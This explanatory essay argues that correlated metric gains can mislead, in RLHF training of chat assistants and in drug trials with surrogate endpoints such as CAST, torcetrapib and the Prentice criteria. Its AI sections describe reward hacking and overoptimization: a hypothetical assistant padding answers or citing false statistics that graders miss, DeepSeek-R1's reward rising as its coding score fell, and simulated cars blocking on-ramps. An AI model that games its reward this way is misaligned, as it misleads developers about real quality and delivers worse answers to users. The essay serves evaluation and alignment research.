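# When several metrics improve together: correlated gains as misleading evidence that optimization is working

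## Why several improving metrics look like proof

Developers of AI systems can seldom directly optimize what they care about. They want an assistant whose answers are correct and useful, but they can't readily measure that, so they train against a measurable proxy and track a handful of other metrics. When those metrics improve too, it is natural to conclude that the training is working. Drug developers have long used blood pressure or cholesterol as a proxy for survival, and have similarly drawn confidence from several such markers improving at once. Whether that confidence is justified depends on why the metrics improved together, which can't be determined from the metrics alone.

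In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary training run, a company is trying to improve a chat assistant and wants to know whether it has succeeded. Over two weeks, the score that guides the training climbs steadily. Test users give the new version more thumbs up than the old one, and its answers get higher marks from a second language model that the company uses for grading. Accuracy also rises on a public benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule.

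The company's *target* is answers that are correct and useful. The *proxy* is the score it trains against. User approval, the judge's marks and the benchmark are *secondary metrics*, which the company watches to see whether the run is going well. All four measures can rise while the target stays where it was. Suppose the assistant has mostly learned to write longer answers, and the scoring model, the users and the judge all rate longer answers higher. Length is then a *common cause*, a factor that moves several metrics at once without moving the target. Or suppose the assistant has begun to cite plausible but false statistics, and neither the users nor the two models catch them. That is a *shared error*, the same mistake on the same cases in the same direction. The two overlap, since a preference for length produces a shared error whenever the longer answer is worse, but they call for different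 remedies. A developer can correct a score for length, but has to notice a shared error before correcting for it.

### Where the numbers come from

The training method in this example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a model that only continues text and first train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it.

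Next they collect preference data. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, many thousands of times over. From these choices the developers train a *reward model*, usually a modified copy of the assistant that outputs a single number instead of text. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted choice:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

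A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the person prefers A, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The last step trains the assistant itself, which researchers at this stage call the *policy*, a rule that turns prompts into responses. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the quantity being maximized as the average of r_RM − λ × KL, where r_RM is the reward model's score, KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

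Razin and colleagues also define a second reward, r_G, the "ground truth" that the preferences are supposed to reflect. The quantity that the algorithm maximizes does not include r_G. Developers reasonably hope that raising r_RM will also raise r_G, but the two match only loosely from the start. According to Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling*, a reward model's agreement with new human choices typically peaks at 60 to 75%.

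RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. That signal is more reliable, but it is still a proxy, since a program can pass its tests without doing what its user wanted.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns readers never to evaluate a system only with the reward model that trained it. It recommends also using human win rates, win rates corrected for length, rates of safety violations, and scores under adversarial prompts. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the standard training dashboard, which plots reward and KL divergence, gives no sign when quality starts to fall. So the company in the example was right to add three more curves, but it is unclear how much each one adds. Lambert and Calandra write that unless developers isolate the parts of the process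 from one another, reward, evaluations and preference agreement can become "contaminated with each other and correlated". This could happen because the people who supplied the preference data have much the same tastes as the test users, or because the judge is closely related to the reward model.

### The case for trusting agreement

Agreement among metrics is evidence, and under the right conditions it is strong evidence. Philosophers of science call this idea the variety-of-evidence thesis. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) examines a version in which positive results from several independent instruments confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from one.

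Suppose, for illustration, that a metric rises with probability 0.8 if the target improved and 0.2 if it did not, and that the company considers the two possibilities equally likely before looking at any metric. A rise is then four times as probable if the target improved as if it did not, so the *likelihood ratio* is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Seeing one metric rise multiplies the odds that the target improved by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, or a probability of 80%.

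Suppose five such metrics rise, and they are independent in the sense that, once we know whether the target improved, the movement of one metric doesn't help predict the movement of the others. The ratios then multiply to four to the fifth power, or 1,024, so the odds that the target improved are 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Few teams do this calculation explicitly, but similar reasoning probably explains why they feel confident when they see several metrics rise.

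If the five metrics are instead copies of one metric, the other four must rise whenever the first does, whatever happened to the target. They add no evidence, so the probability stays at 80%. Real dashboards fall between these extremes. For example, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten model judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

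Metrics that are normally independent may still have a small chance of all failing together, which also undermines the evidence from their agreement. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through the case of witnesses at a police line-up. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is so badly run that nearly every witness will pick the suspect regardless of guilt, then, starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Past a certain point, each further agreeing witness lowers that probability, because unanimity among many witnesses is a sign that something is wrong with the line-up.

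The same arithmetic applies to the metrics. Add to the example a 10% chance that some common cause, such as length, lifts every metric whether or not the target improved:

| Metrics, all rising | Fully independent | Copies of one metric | Independent, but with a 10% chance of a common cause that lifts all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% | 80% |
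| 10 | over 99.99% | 80% | 66% |

With five metrics, the odds fall from 1,024 to 1 to about 4 to 1, the same as for a single trustworthy metric. Ten rising metrics are weaker evidence of improvement than three. The 10% is made up, but a developer who wants to claim the 99.9% has to argue, from something other than the curves, that the true figure is very close to zero.

Two positive reports from the same source can sometimes confirm a hypothesis more than two reports from different sources, even when the source may be biased, as Osimani and Landes show in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. In their model, which pair confirms more depends on how the likelihood ratios of the biased and unbiased sources compare. A somewhat biased instrument that rarely falsely shows improvement can be worth consulting twice. It therefore makes sense to ask how often a metric would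 have risen even if the optimization weren't working before asking how many other metrics agree with it.

### What optimization changes

The figure of 0.2 in the example, the chance of a rise without improvement, has to come from somewhere. A developer might estimate it from past versions of the assistant, which people changed for all sorts of reasons. In training, though, an algorithm is searching for whatever raises the reward, and it is good at searching. The reward goes up in nearly every run that does not crash. If it rises with probability 0.99 when the target improves and also with probability 0.99 when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 1. Even odds stay even. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, models unreliable sources in much this way, as systematically biased ones, and in the extreme case such a source delivers a positive report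 no matter what. A rising reward curve is good evidence that the optimizer works. (A flat one is informative too: it suggests a bug.)

The same problem affects any secondary metric that rewards the same features as the proxy. If the policy has learned to write longer answers because they score higher, the judge's scores and users' approval will rise for that reason alone, and their ratios will move towards 1 too, even though nobody trained on them. If the benchmark keeps its ratio of 4, the company has four rising curves but little more evidence than the benchmark alone provides.

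The standard way to detect overfitting, where a model has merely memorized its training examples, is to test it on examples it has not seen. Lambert distinguishes overfitting from *overoptimization*, in which the policy gets better at earning reward on both old and new prompts, but the reward no longer matches what users need. Scoring new prompts with the same reward model will therefore show a real gain in reward, so this test does not detect the problem.

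*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives a small example of a second metric exposing a problem. While the team trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward trended upwards but the model's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined. The team diagnosed reward hacking, meaning that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward. The Codeforces score could fall while the reward rose because it depends on whether a program passes its tests, however helpful the text around it sounds. If the only other metric had come from a judge with the same biases as the reward model, both might well have gone up.

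A rising proxy is not in itself a bad sign. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, seems right that the target can improve, stagnate or regress when a proxy improves, and that finding out which has happened requires measurement.

### Two questions that a correlation can answer

Validating metrics on old answers doesn't show whether an intervention that raises the score also improves the target. The company had experts grade a thousand old answers and found that those with high scores were mostly good. A developer might cite this as validation of the metrics, but it shows only that good answers tend to score high.

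*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that a proxy can correlate with the target under ordinary behavior and still make the target much worse when optimized. In one experiment, a traffic simulator has a few self-driving cars moving among many human drivers. The target is short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate clearly under ordinary driving. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, while the drivers stuck on the ramps never got to work. The true reward, which penalizes commuting time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

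They found the same pattern in all five of their test environments, including a small RLHF experiment in which a large reward model served as the target and a smaller one as the proxy. The true reward started at 16.37 and fell to 9.16 when the policy optimized the proxy without restraint. With the usual penalty on KL divergence, it rose slightly to 16.81, so the proxy was usable when optimization was limited.

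The explanation is that a correlation describes the cases in the sample. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the sample contained next to nothing about what average speed is worth when they do. Optimization goes looking for exactly such cases. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a bound, with both gains counted in standard deviations under the original policy:

gain in target ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

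Here r is the original correlation and χ² measures how far behaviour has moved, with a heavy weight on actions that used to be rare. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, which most people would call excellent. If χ² is 4, the proxy must rise by 0.87 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any gain in the target; if χ² is 100, it must rise by 4.4. With a smaller rise, the target may still have improved, but the correlation no longer guarantees it. Many different proxies share the same r, and only some are harmless to optimize, so *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains agents against the worst proxy that a given correlation allows. Statisticians who study clinical trials use the term "surrogate paradox" for a treatment that improves a marker which tracks health but harms the patients.

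Tests of reward models show the same gap between the two questions. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, scored 113 reward models on how often they picked the right answer out of four. They then had each model choose the best of 16 responses on a range of tasks, and the two results correlated at 0.87. This kind of selection is a mild intervention, because it only chooses among responses the policy has already written. When the team used 17 of the reward models to train policies, benchmark scores identified the weak ones but did not usefully rank the rest. The decent ones led to similar results, except for some top scorers that improved the policy little, mainly because they had been trained from a different starting model than the policy. The team concludes that accuracy is a prerequisite but "not sufficient".

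A correlation can help answer the second question if each data point is an intervention. *R-Align* (2026) compares reward models by the quality of the policies trained with them. Accuracy alone predicted that quality weakly, while a score that also considered whether the reward model's reasoning was sound predicted it far better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one dataset.

A useful secondary metric is an *independent check*, meaning that it tracks the target without sharing the errors of the proxy, such as a reward model. It should still correlate with the proxy, because both follow the target. A random number generator would be uncorrelated with the proxy but useless as a check. Suppose the proxy and the check each equal the target plus an error, and the target and both errors have equal variance. If the errors are unrelated, the proxy and the check correlate at 0.5. If the errors correlate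 with each other at 0.5, the correlation between the proxy and the check rises to 0.75. A developer who chose the check that agreed more with the proxy would therefore pick the worse one.

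## Drug trials that improved the markers and harmed patients, 1989 to 2006

Medicine has the best-documented cases of a proxy improving while the target got worse, because large drug trials compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in a control group. Such trials take years and thousands of patients, so drug developers often use a proxy, called a *surrogate endpoint*. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose organizers stopped two drugs in 1989, cardiologists had relied on a single misleading marker. With the cholesterol drug torcetrapib, which failed in 2006, several markers improved together, and so did a standard risk score that combines them.

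### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, in which the lower chambers of the heart contract too early. Patients often don't notice these beats. Doctors find them with a Holter monitor, a portable recorder that the patient wears for about a day.

By the 1980s, doctors had good reasons to want to suppress these extra beats. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year, about half of them suddenly and presumably from a disturbed heart rhythm. Patients with frequent extra beats died more often. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) notes that the beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, which suggests they were more than a sign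 of a badly damaged heart. It was also plausible that the beats caused deaths, since an early beat can set off a fast, chaotic rhythm that kills.

Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed extra heartbeats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder arrhythmias that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Maloney writes that doctors also used them widely to suppress benign extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

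Nobody had shown that suppressing the extra beats saved lives. Beta-blockers did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but they have many other effects on the heart. Trials of other antiarrhythmic drugs had found no significant benefit, and several had not found even a favorable trend. The registry entry notes that most of these trials were small, most did not select patients with frequent extra beats, and the doses may have been wrong. These were fair reasons to discount the results, but the little direct evidence about survival was still discouraging, and the case for the drugs rested on their effect on the marker, extra beats.

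To settle the question, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, first ran a pilot study of 500 patients, which confirmed that a larger trial was feasible but was too small to measure any effect on deaths. The full trial began enrolling in 1987. Patients needed at least six extra beats an hour, a reduced pumping capacity, and no symptoms or only mild ones. Doctors then adjusted each patient's drug and dose during an initial period when both doctor and patient knew what the patient was taking. The institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, states that patients could continue only if the drug eliminated at least 80% of the extra beats and 90% of the short runs of rapid beats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) met this threshold. The researchers randomly assigned these responders to continue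 on active drug or take a placebo.

Everyone given a drug in the main phase had therefore already shown the improvement in the marker that doctors hoped for. If suppressing the beats saved lives in anyone, it should have done so in these patients.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data. Among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) summarizes the 1991 final report, which counted 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo after an average of ten months. The report compared encainide with placebo in 857 patients (432 on the drug, 425 on placebo) and flecainide with placebo in 641 (323 and 318).

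| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators did not know why. A common explanation since then is that these drugs make lethal rhythms more likely when part of the heart muscle is short of blood, as eventually happens in people with coronary disease. Counting extra beats with a Holter monitor on an ordinary day does not measure that risk.

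The other outcomes a doctor might have watched did not reveal the harm either. Fainting, heart failure, angina, the need for a pacemaker and nonlethal episodes of rapid heartbeat were about equally common in the two groups. Even the excess deaths would have been easy to miss without a placebo group, because 8.3% of treated patients died in ten months, and 8 to 15% of heart attack survivors usually die within a year. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) puts one-year mortality in the placebo group at an unusually low 3.9%.

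Selection probably explains part of that. A later analysis compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The easy group had 41% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, and 34% fewer after adjustment for differences such as age and heart function. A good response to the drugs was therefore a sign that a patient was going to do better anyway. The drugs more than doubled the death rate among responders, but a cardiologist who compared responders with non-responders would have found that the responders lived longer, and might well have credited the drugs.

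The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, which had not shown significant harm by 1989. The researchers now also compared the drug with placebo or no treatment during the first two weeks, which had previously lacked a control group. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 in the control group. The investigators stopped the two-week comparison in 1991. The longer phase found no significant difference, so a trial that counted events only after the first two weeks would have missed most of the harm.

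### Torcetrapib and ILLUMINATE

A cardiologist in 1989 could reasonably have concluded that one marker was not enough to judge a drug by, but the developers of torcetrapib had several. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries cholesterol that builds up in artery walls, and lowering it with statins prevents heart attacks. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries cholesterol away from tissues, and people with more of it have less heart disease. Sviridov (2014), in *High-Density Lipoprotein*, describes the link between HDL and heart disease as about as firmly established as any in medicine.

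A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and related particles, so blocking it should both raise HDL and lower LDL. Some Japanese families with mutations in the CETP gene had high HDL and low LDL, which seemed to support this. Pfizer's torcetrapib was the first CETP inhibitor to reach a large outcome trial.

That trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All took the statin atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72%, from 49 to 83 mg/dL, and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%, from 80 to 58. Blood sugar control also improved. In December 2006, after a median of 550 days, the organizers ended the trial because cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent on torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 9 to 44%) and deaths were 58% more frequent (14 to 119%). In absolute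 terms, the event rate was 1.2 percentage points higher and the death rate 0.4 points higher.

More patients died on torcetrapib than in the control group, from both cardiovascular and other causes. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) lists 49 cardiovascular deaths on torcetrapib against 35 in the control group, and 40 deaths from other causes against 20. Nine patients on torcetrapib died of infections, compared with none in the control group, and 24 died of cancer, compared with 14. These counts are small, but cholesterol measurements would not have led anyone to look for excess deaths from infection or cancer.

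The improvements in HDL and LDL in this trial were closer to one piece of evidence than two, because torcetrapib produced both by blocking CETP, the protein that transfers cholesterol between particles. Together they showed that the drug blocked CETP, which the developers already knew, but not whether blocking it with this molecule would help patients.

One marker did worsen, as systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) rose by an average of 5.4 mmHg. Smaller studies before ILLUMINATE had already found an increase, so the developers had a warning along with the improvement in cholesterol.

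### The molecule or the mechanism

After Pfizer's torcetrapib failed, other companies had to decide whether to keep developing CETP inhibitors. If the harm came from a toxic side effect of the torcetrapib molecule, a drug without that side effect might still work, but there was no reason to continue if blocking CETP was itself harmful or useless.

Aldosterone and sodium rose in patients on torcetrapib, and 2.3% of them developed low potassium, against 0.6% of the control group. Aldosterone, a hormone from the adrenal glands, raises blood pressure by making the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium. In later laboratory work, torcetrapib made adrenal cells release more aldosterone and cortisol. It also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP for the drug to block, so this effect must come from some other action of the molecule.

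Whether the effect killed people is harder to establish. Among patients on torcetrapib, those with a larger fall in potassium or a larger rise in bicarbonate, both signs of excess aldosterone, died more often. Yet ACC's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose systolic pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. This is only weak evidence against blood pressure as the main cause, because the groups were not randomly assigned and may have differed in many other ways, and the same kind of comparison made antiarrhythmic drugs look beneficial.

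Sviridov argues that side effects can't account for the whole result. On the theory behind the drug, he reasons, lowering LDL should have reduced deaths by 25% and raising HDL should have reduced them by 75%. The side effects would have had to cancel both benefits and add a further 25%, about 125% in all, which he finds highly unlikely. (The 25% increase was in cardiovascular events; deaths rose by 58%.)

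The argument depends heavily on the 75%. If raising HDL with a drug does nothing, the side effects only had to cancel the benefit of lowering LDL. Nurmohamed and colleagues cite a 22% reduction in cardiovascular risk for each 39 mg/dL of LDL lowering. At that rate, a fall of 22 mg/dL would reduce risk by about 13%, and the side effects would have had to raise the event rate by some 44% to produce the observed result, which is a large effect but smaller than the harm from encainide and flecainide.

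The later drugs of the class made it possible to separate the two explanations. Nurmohamed and colleagues, whose affiliations include a company developing a newer CETP inhibitor, review the trials:

| Drug and trial | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 25% more frequent |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | +31 to 40% | Almost unchanged | No significant difference |
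| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | 12,092 | +95% in an earlier trial | −31%, probably overstated | 12.9% against 12.8% on placebo |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 30,449 | +138% in an earlier trial | −41% or −17%, depending on the assay | 10.8% against 11.8% on placebo |

None of the three later drugs raised mortality, and none had torcetrapib's marked effect on blood pressure, so the harm probably came from side effects specific to torcetrapib. But the evidence also weakened the theory behind the whole class, that raising HDL prevents heart disease. Dalcetrapib raised HDL with almost no effect on LDL and did not help patients. Anacetrapib more than doubled HDL in earlier tests, yet its benefit in REVEAL was about what one would expect from its modest lowering of LDL-type cholesterol alone. Genetic variants that raise only HDL don't protect people from heart disease either. Sviridov was therefore right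 to doubt that a version of torcetrapib without the side effects would deliver the benefit expected from raising HDL.

Evacetrapib is still hard to reconcile with this account, since it lowered LDL but prevented no events. Nurmohamed and colleagues argue that a median follow-up of 26 months was too short and that the LDL reduction was smaller than it looked. The first point is plausible, because the benefit of anacetrapib also took about three years to appear, although the argument is convenient for people developing another drug of the class. The second has good support. In REVEAL, the routine test showed LDL 41% lower than on placebo, but a more accurate reference method, used on 2,000 patients, showed it only 17% lower. The number of LDL-type particles, which doctors estimate from a protein called apoB, was 18% lower. The routine test becomes unreliable at the very low LDL levels that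 a successful LDL drug produces.

### Blood samples from the third month

In *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018) used blood Pfizer had stored from ILLUMINATE to test whether a different measurement could have revealed the harm early. They used two samples from each of 494 participants, one taken before treatment and one three months into it. About half of the participants later died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure. The team matched each participant who had one of these events with someone in the same arm who had none but was similar in age, sex, diabetes, heart disease and statin dose.

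The team then measured 1,129 proteins in every sample, using short pieces of modified DNA that each bind to one protein. After quality checks, they had usable data on 986 proteins from 249 people on torcetrapib and 223 in the control arm.

Williams and colleagues calculated two estimates of each person's risk of a cardiovascular event over 550 days. The first, the Framingham score, combines established risk factors such as cholesterol and blood pressure. The second used nine proteins. Researchers had built and validated this protein score earlier in patients with stable coronary disease, and Williams and colleagues applied it to the torcetrapib data without refitting it.

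| Change over three months, in percentage points | Torcetrapib arm | Control arm | Difference between arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham score | −1.5 (from 6.1% to 4.6%) | +0.1 (from 6.1% to 6.2%) | About −1.5 |
| 9-protein score | +0.65 | −0.43 | +1.08 |
| Cardiovascular events in the full trial | | | +1.2 |

The Framingham score predicted that torcetrapib would cut risk by a quarter, but the drug raised it by a quarter in the trial. The score included blood pressure, which was the known warning sign, but the large improvement in cholesterol outweighed it, so the calculation would have reassured a developer who was worried about blood pressure.

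The score failed because it was fitted to data from people whose high HDL was natural, and it counted the artificial rise from torcetrapib as equally beneficial. When a drug changes the cholesterol inputs, the score adds little to the cholesterol tests, although it appears to assess the patient as a whole. An average of the metrics on a developer's dashboard has the same weakness if one cause moves most of them.

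The nine proteins came from a wider range of processes, including inflammation and damage to the heart muscle, and the developers of torcetrapib had not designed the drug to change them. In the wider survey of 986 proteins, torcetrapib changed 200, against 18 in the control arm. Earlier work had linked 200 proteins to cardiovascular events, and 49 of these changed on torcetrapib, 37 of them also in the direction of higher risk. Many of the changes involved immunity and inflammation, which might be relevant to the deaths from infection. The range of proteins mattered because adding one more well-known marker would not necessarily have helped. C-reactive protein, a common measure of inflammation that tracks the benefit of statins, did not predict the harm.

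The close match between 1.08 and 1.2 is less impressive than it looks, partly because about half the people in the sample had an event, compared with about one in twenty in the full trial. The score differed between the arms by 1.55 points among people who had events and by 0.52 among those who didn't. Reweighting to match the full trial gives a difference of roughly 0.6, so the score matched the direction of the true difference and perhaps half its size. The definitions of an event also differed somewhat. Part of the 1.08 comes from the fall in the control arm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to earlier increases in statin dose. Those increases should have affected both arms equally, so they don't bias the comparison, but Williams and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

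The analysis was also retrospective, done after torcetrapib was known to be harmful. The team did not test how well the score predicted which individuals would have events. Four of the nine authors worked for SomaLogic, which makes the protein test, and two more worked for Pfizer, though researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, repeated the main statistical analyses. The most serious gap is that the team studied only one drug, and a harmful one, so they could not measure how often the score also rises in patients on harmless drugs. If it does so often, it is a poor warning of harm. Williams and colleagues suggest running the same test on evacetrapib, dalcetrapib and anacetrapib.

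In *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (2025), Brody, Sitlani and colleagues investigated which of the 200 proteins might have caused the harm and which merely reflected it. They used Mendelian randomization, which relies on people inheriting genetic variants more or less at random. If a variant raises the level of a protein, and people who carry it also have higher blood pressure, the protein probably affects blood pressure.

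The team first excluded 70 protein measurements influenced by cholesterol and other blood fats, because they wanted to study effects unrelated to the drug's purpose. Suitable genetic variants existed for 95 of the remaining proteins. Seventeen of these proteins affected at least one of 19 health outcomes, and for seven the direction matched what had happened in ILLUMINATE (the abstract counts six). Six proteins affected blood pressure, four of them in the direction that would explain why it rose in patients taking torcetrapib.

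That adds only a little support for the side-effect explanation. If each of the six blood pressure results had been a coin toss, four or more would have matched about a third of the time. One of the four matches is also puzzling. Torcetrapib lowered the level of a protein called PDE5A, and the genetic analysis associates lower levels with higher blood pressure, yet drugs such as sildenafil block the same protein and lower blood pressure. The study also cannot settle the dispute over mechanism, because it excluded the cholesterol-related proteins on the assumption that the harm was specific to torcetrapib.

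The study's more useful result may be its reverse analysis, which tested whether diseases and risk factors change the proteins. They did for 96 of the 131 protein measurements unrelated to blood fats. Most of the proteins that changed on torcetrapib therefore look like consequences of what was happening in the body. A developer can still use such a protein as a warning, but it isn't good enough as a proxy to optimize, because a drug could suppress the protein without affecting the disease.

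### Markers that held up

Improving some surrogates has helped patients, and blood pressure is the best example. People with high blood pressure have more strokes, but that alone is the same kind of evidence that supported suppressing extra heartbeats. The evidence for blood pressure is stronger because researchers lowered it and counted strokes. In the Systolic Hypertension in the Elderly Program, which reported in 1991, 4,736 people aged 60 or over took either a placebo or a treatment that began with a diuretic. Over five years, 5.2% of the treated group had a stroke, compared with 8.2% of the placebo group. Trials of blood pressure drugs that work in quite different ways have also found fewer strokes.

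The variety of drugs matters as much as the number of trials. A single drug might lower blood pressure but prevent strokes through some unrelated effect. When drugs with different mechanisms and side effects all lower blood pressure and prevent strokes, the fall in blood pressure is the most likely shared cause. This is much stronger evidence than several markers improving together in patients who all take the same drug, because one drug's peculiarities can't explain the same result across all of them.

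LDL cholesterol has a similar record. In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), Ray, who has led several major cholesterol trials, defended US regulators' approval of a new pill on its LDL results alone. He said that lowering LDL by five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events, and that the benefit depends on how far LDL falls. He also mentioned forthcoming outcome trials of inclisiran, an injected drug that lowers LDL. Later that month, 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reported that inclisiran had reduced major cardiovascular events compared with placebo.

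Torcetrapib lowered LDL too, of course. A good surrogate can predict the benefit that a drug delivers through the marker, but it can't rule out harm that the drug causes by another route. The record for LDL makes it reasonable to expect a new LDL drug to prevent heart attacks, provided that the drug does nothing else of importance, and establishing that takes safety data. (The formal criteria that statisticians have proposed for surrogates turn largely on this condition.)

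Changing a marker can fail to help patients even when genetic evidence strongly links it to disease. Lipoprotein(a), a particle related to LDL, raises the risk of heart disease in people who inherit high levels of it. In November 2026 the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reported that the drug pelacarsen lowered it by 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 patients with cardiovascular disease but did not change cardiovascular events. Ray told Campbell that he still considers lipoprotein(a) a cause of heart disease but is less sure that lowering it helps in all circumstances. The patients were already receiving treatment for other risk factors, and they may have needed to start pelacarsen earlier or take it for longer. These explanations are reasonable, but they resemble the reasons researchers gave in the 1980s for discounting the early antiarrhythmic trials, and only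 another outcome trial can test them.

CETP inhibitors have returned as drugs for lowering LDL. The European Commission approved one, obicetrapib, for this use in September 2026, and Britain's regulator did the same in November, as the MHRA's *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia* (2026) announced. According to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia* (2026), the European approval requires further evidence of efficacy after approval, including the final results of PREVAIL, a trial that counts cardiovascular events. The company expects interim results in early 2027.

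## Why a well-correlated marker can still mislead, in statistics from 1989 to 2026

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice argued that a marker should be called a "surrogate" only if testing whether a treatment affects the marker is also a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the outcome. This was stricter than the practice of other researchers, who generally accepted a marker if it correlated well with the outcome and had a plausible biological link to it. Correlation alone falls well short of Prentice's standard, and several correlated markers can all fail to meet it.

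### Prentice's criteria

Prentice turned his definition into conditions that researchers can compare with data. Write x for the treatment a patient receives, S(t) for the history of the patient's marker up to time t, and λ for the death rate at time t. Then S is a surrogate for survival if

λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

The inequality requires the marker to carry some information about the risk of death, which any correlated marker does. The equality, which statisticians now call the Prentice criterion, is much harder to satisfy because it requires treated and untreated patients with the same marker history to die at the same rate.

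The marker therefore has to capture every effect the treatment has on the outcome. Suppose researchers comparing two cancer drugs want to use the disappearance of a tumor as a surrogate for survival. The drugs must not differ in life-threatening side effects or in their effects on cancer elsewhere in the body. They also must not differ in their effect on survival among patients whose tumors remain, so tumor disappearance fails as a surrogate if one drug prolongs these patients' lives by shrinking their tumors more.

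Choosing a different marker often doesn't solve the problem. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of breast cancer deaths in trials of mammography. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease, since otherwise screening might still change their risk. It also has to be narrow enough that, once a woman has the diagnosis, earlier screening makes no difference to her risk of dying of it. There may be no definition that meets both conditions.

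Whether a marker meets the criterion also depends on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. If a trial recorded both the marker and deaths, researchers can test the criterion by checking whether treatment still predicts death after they adjust for the marker. A small trial can easily miss a remaining effect, so passing this test is weak evidence. Prentice expected researchers to usually need a biological argument as well.

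For the company with the chat assistant, the criterion would mean that answers with the same reward score are equally good, whether the old or the newly trained assistant wrote them. If the new assistant gets some of its score from false statistics, its answers will be worse than old answers with the same score. Experts could discover this by comparing old and new answers with equal scores, but not by grading old answers alone.

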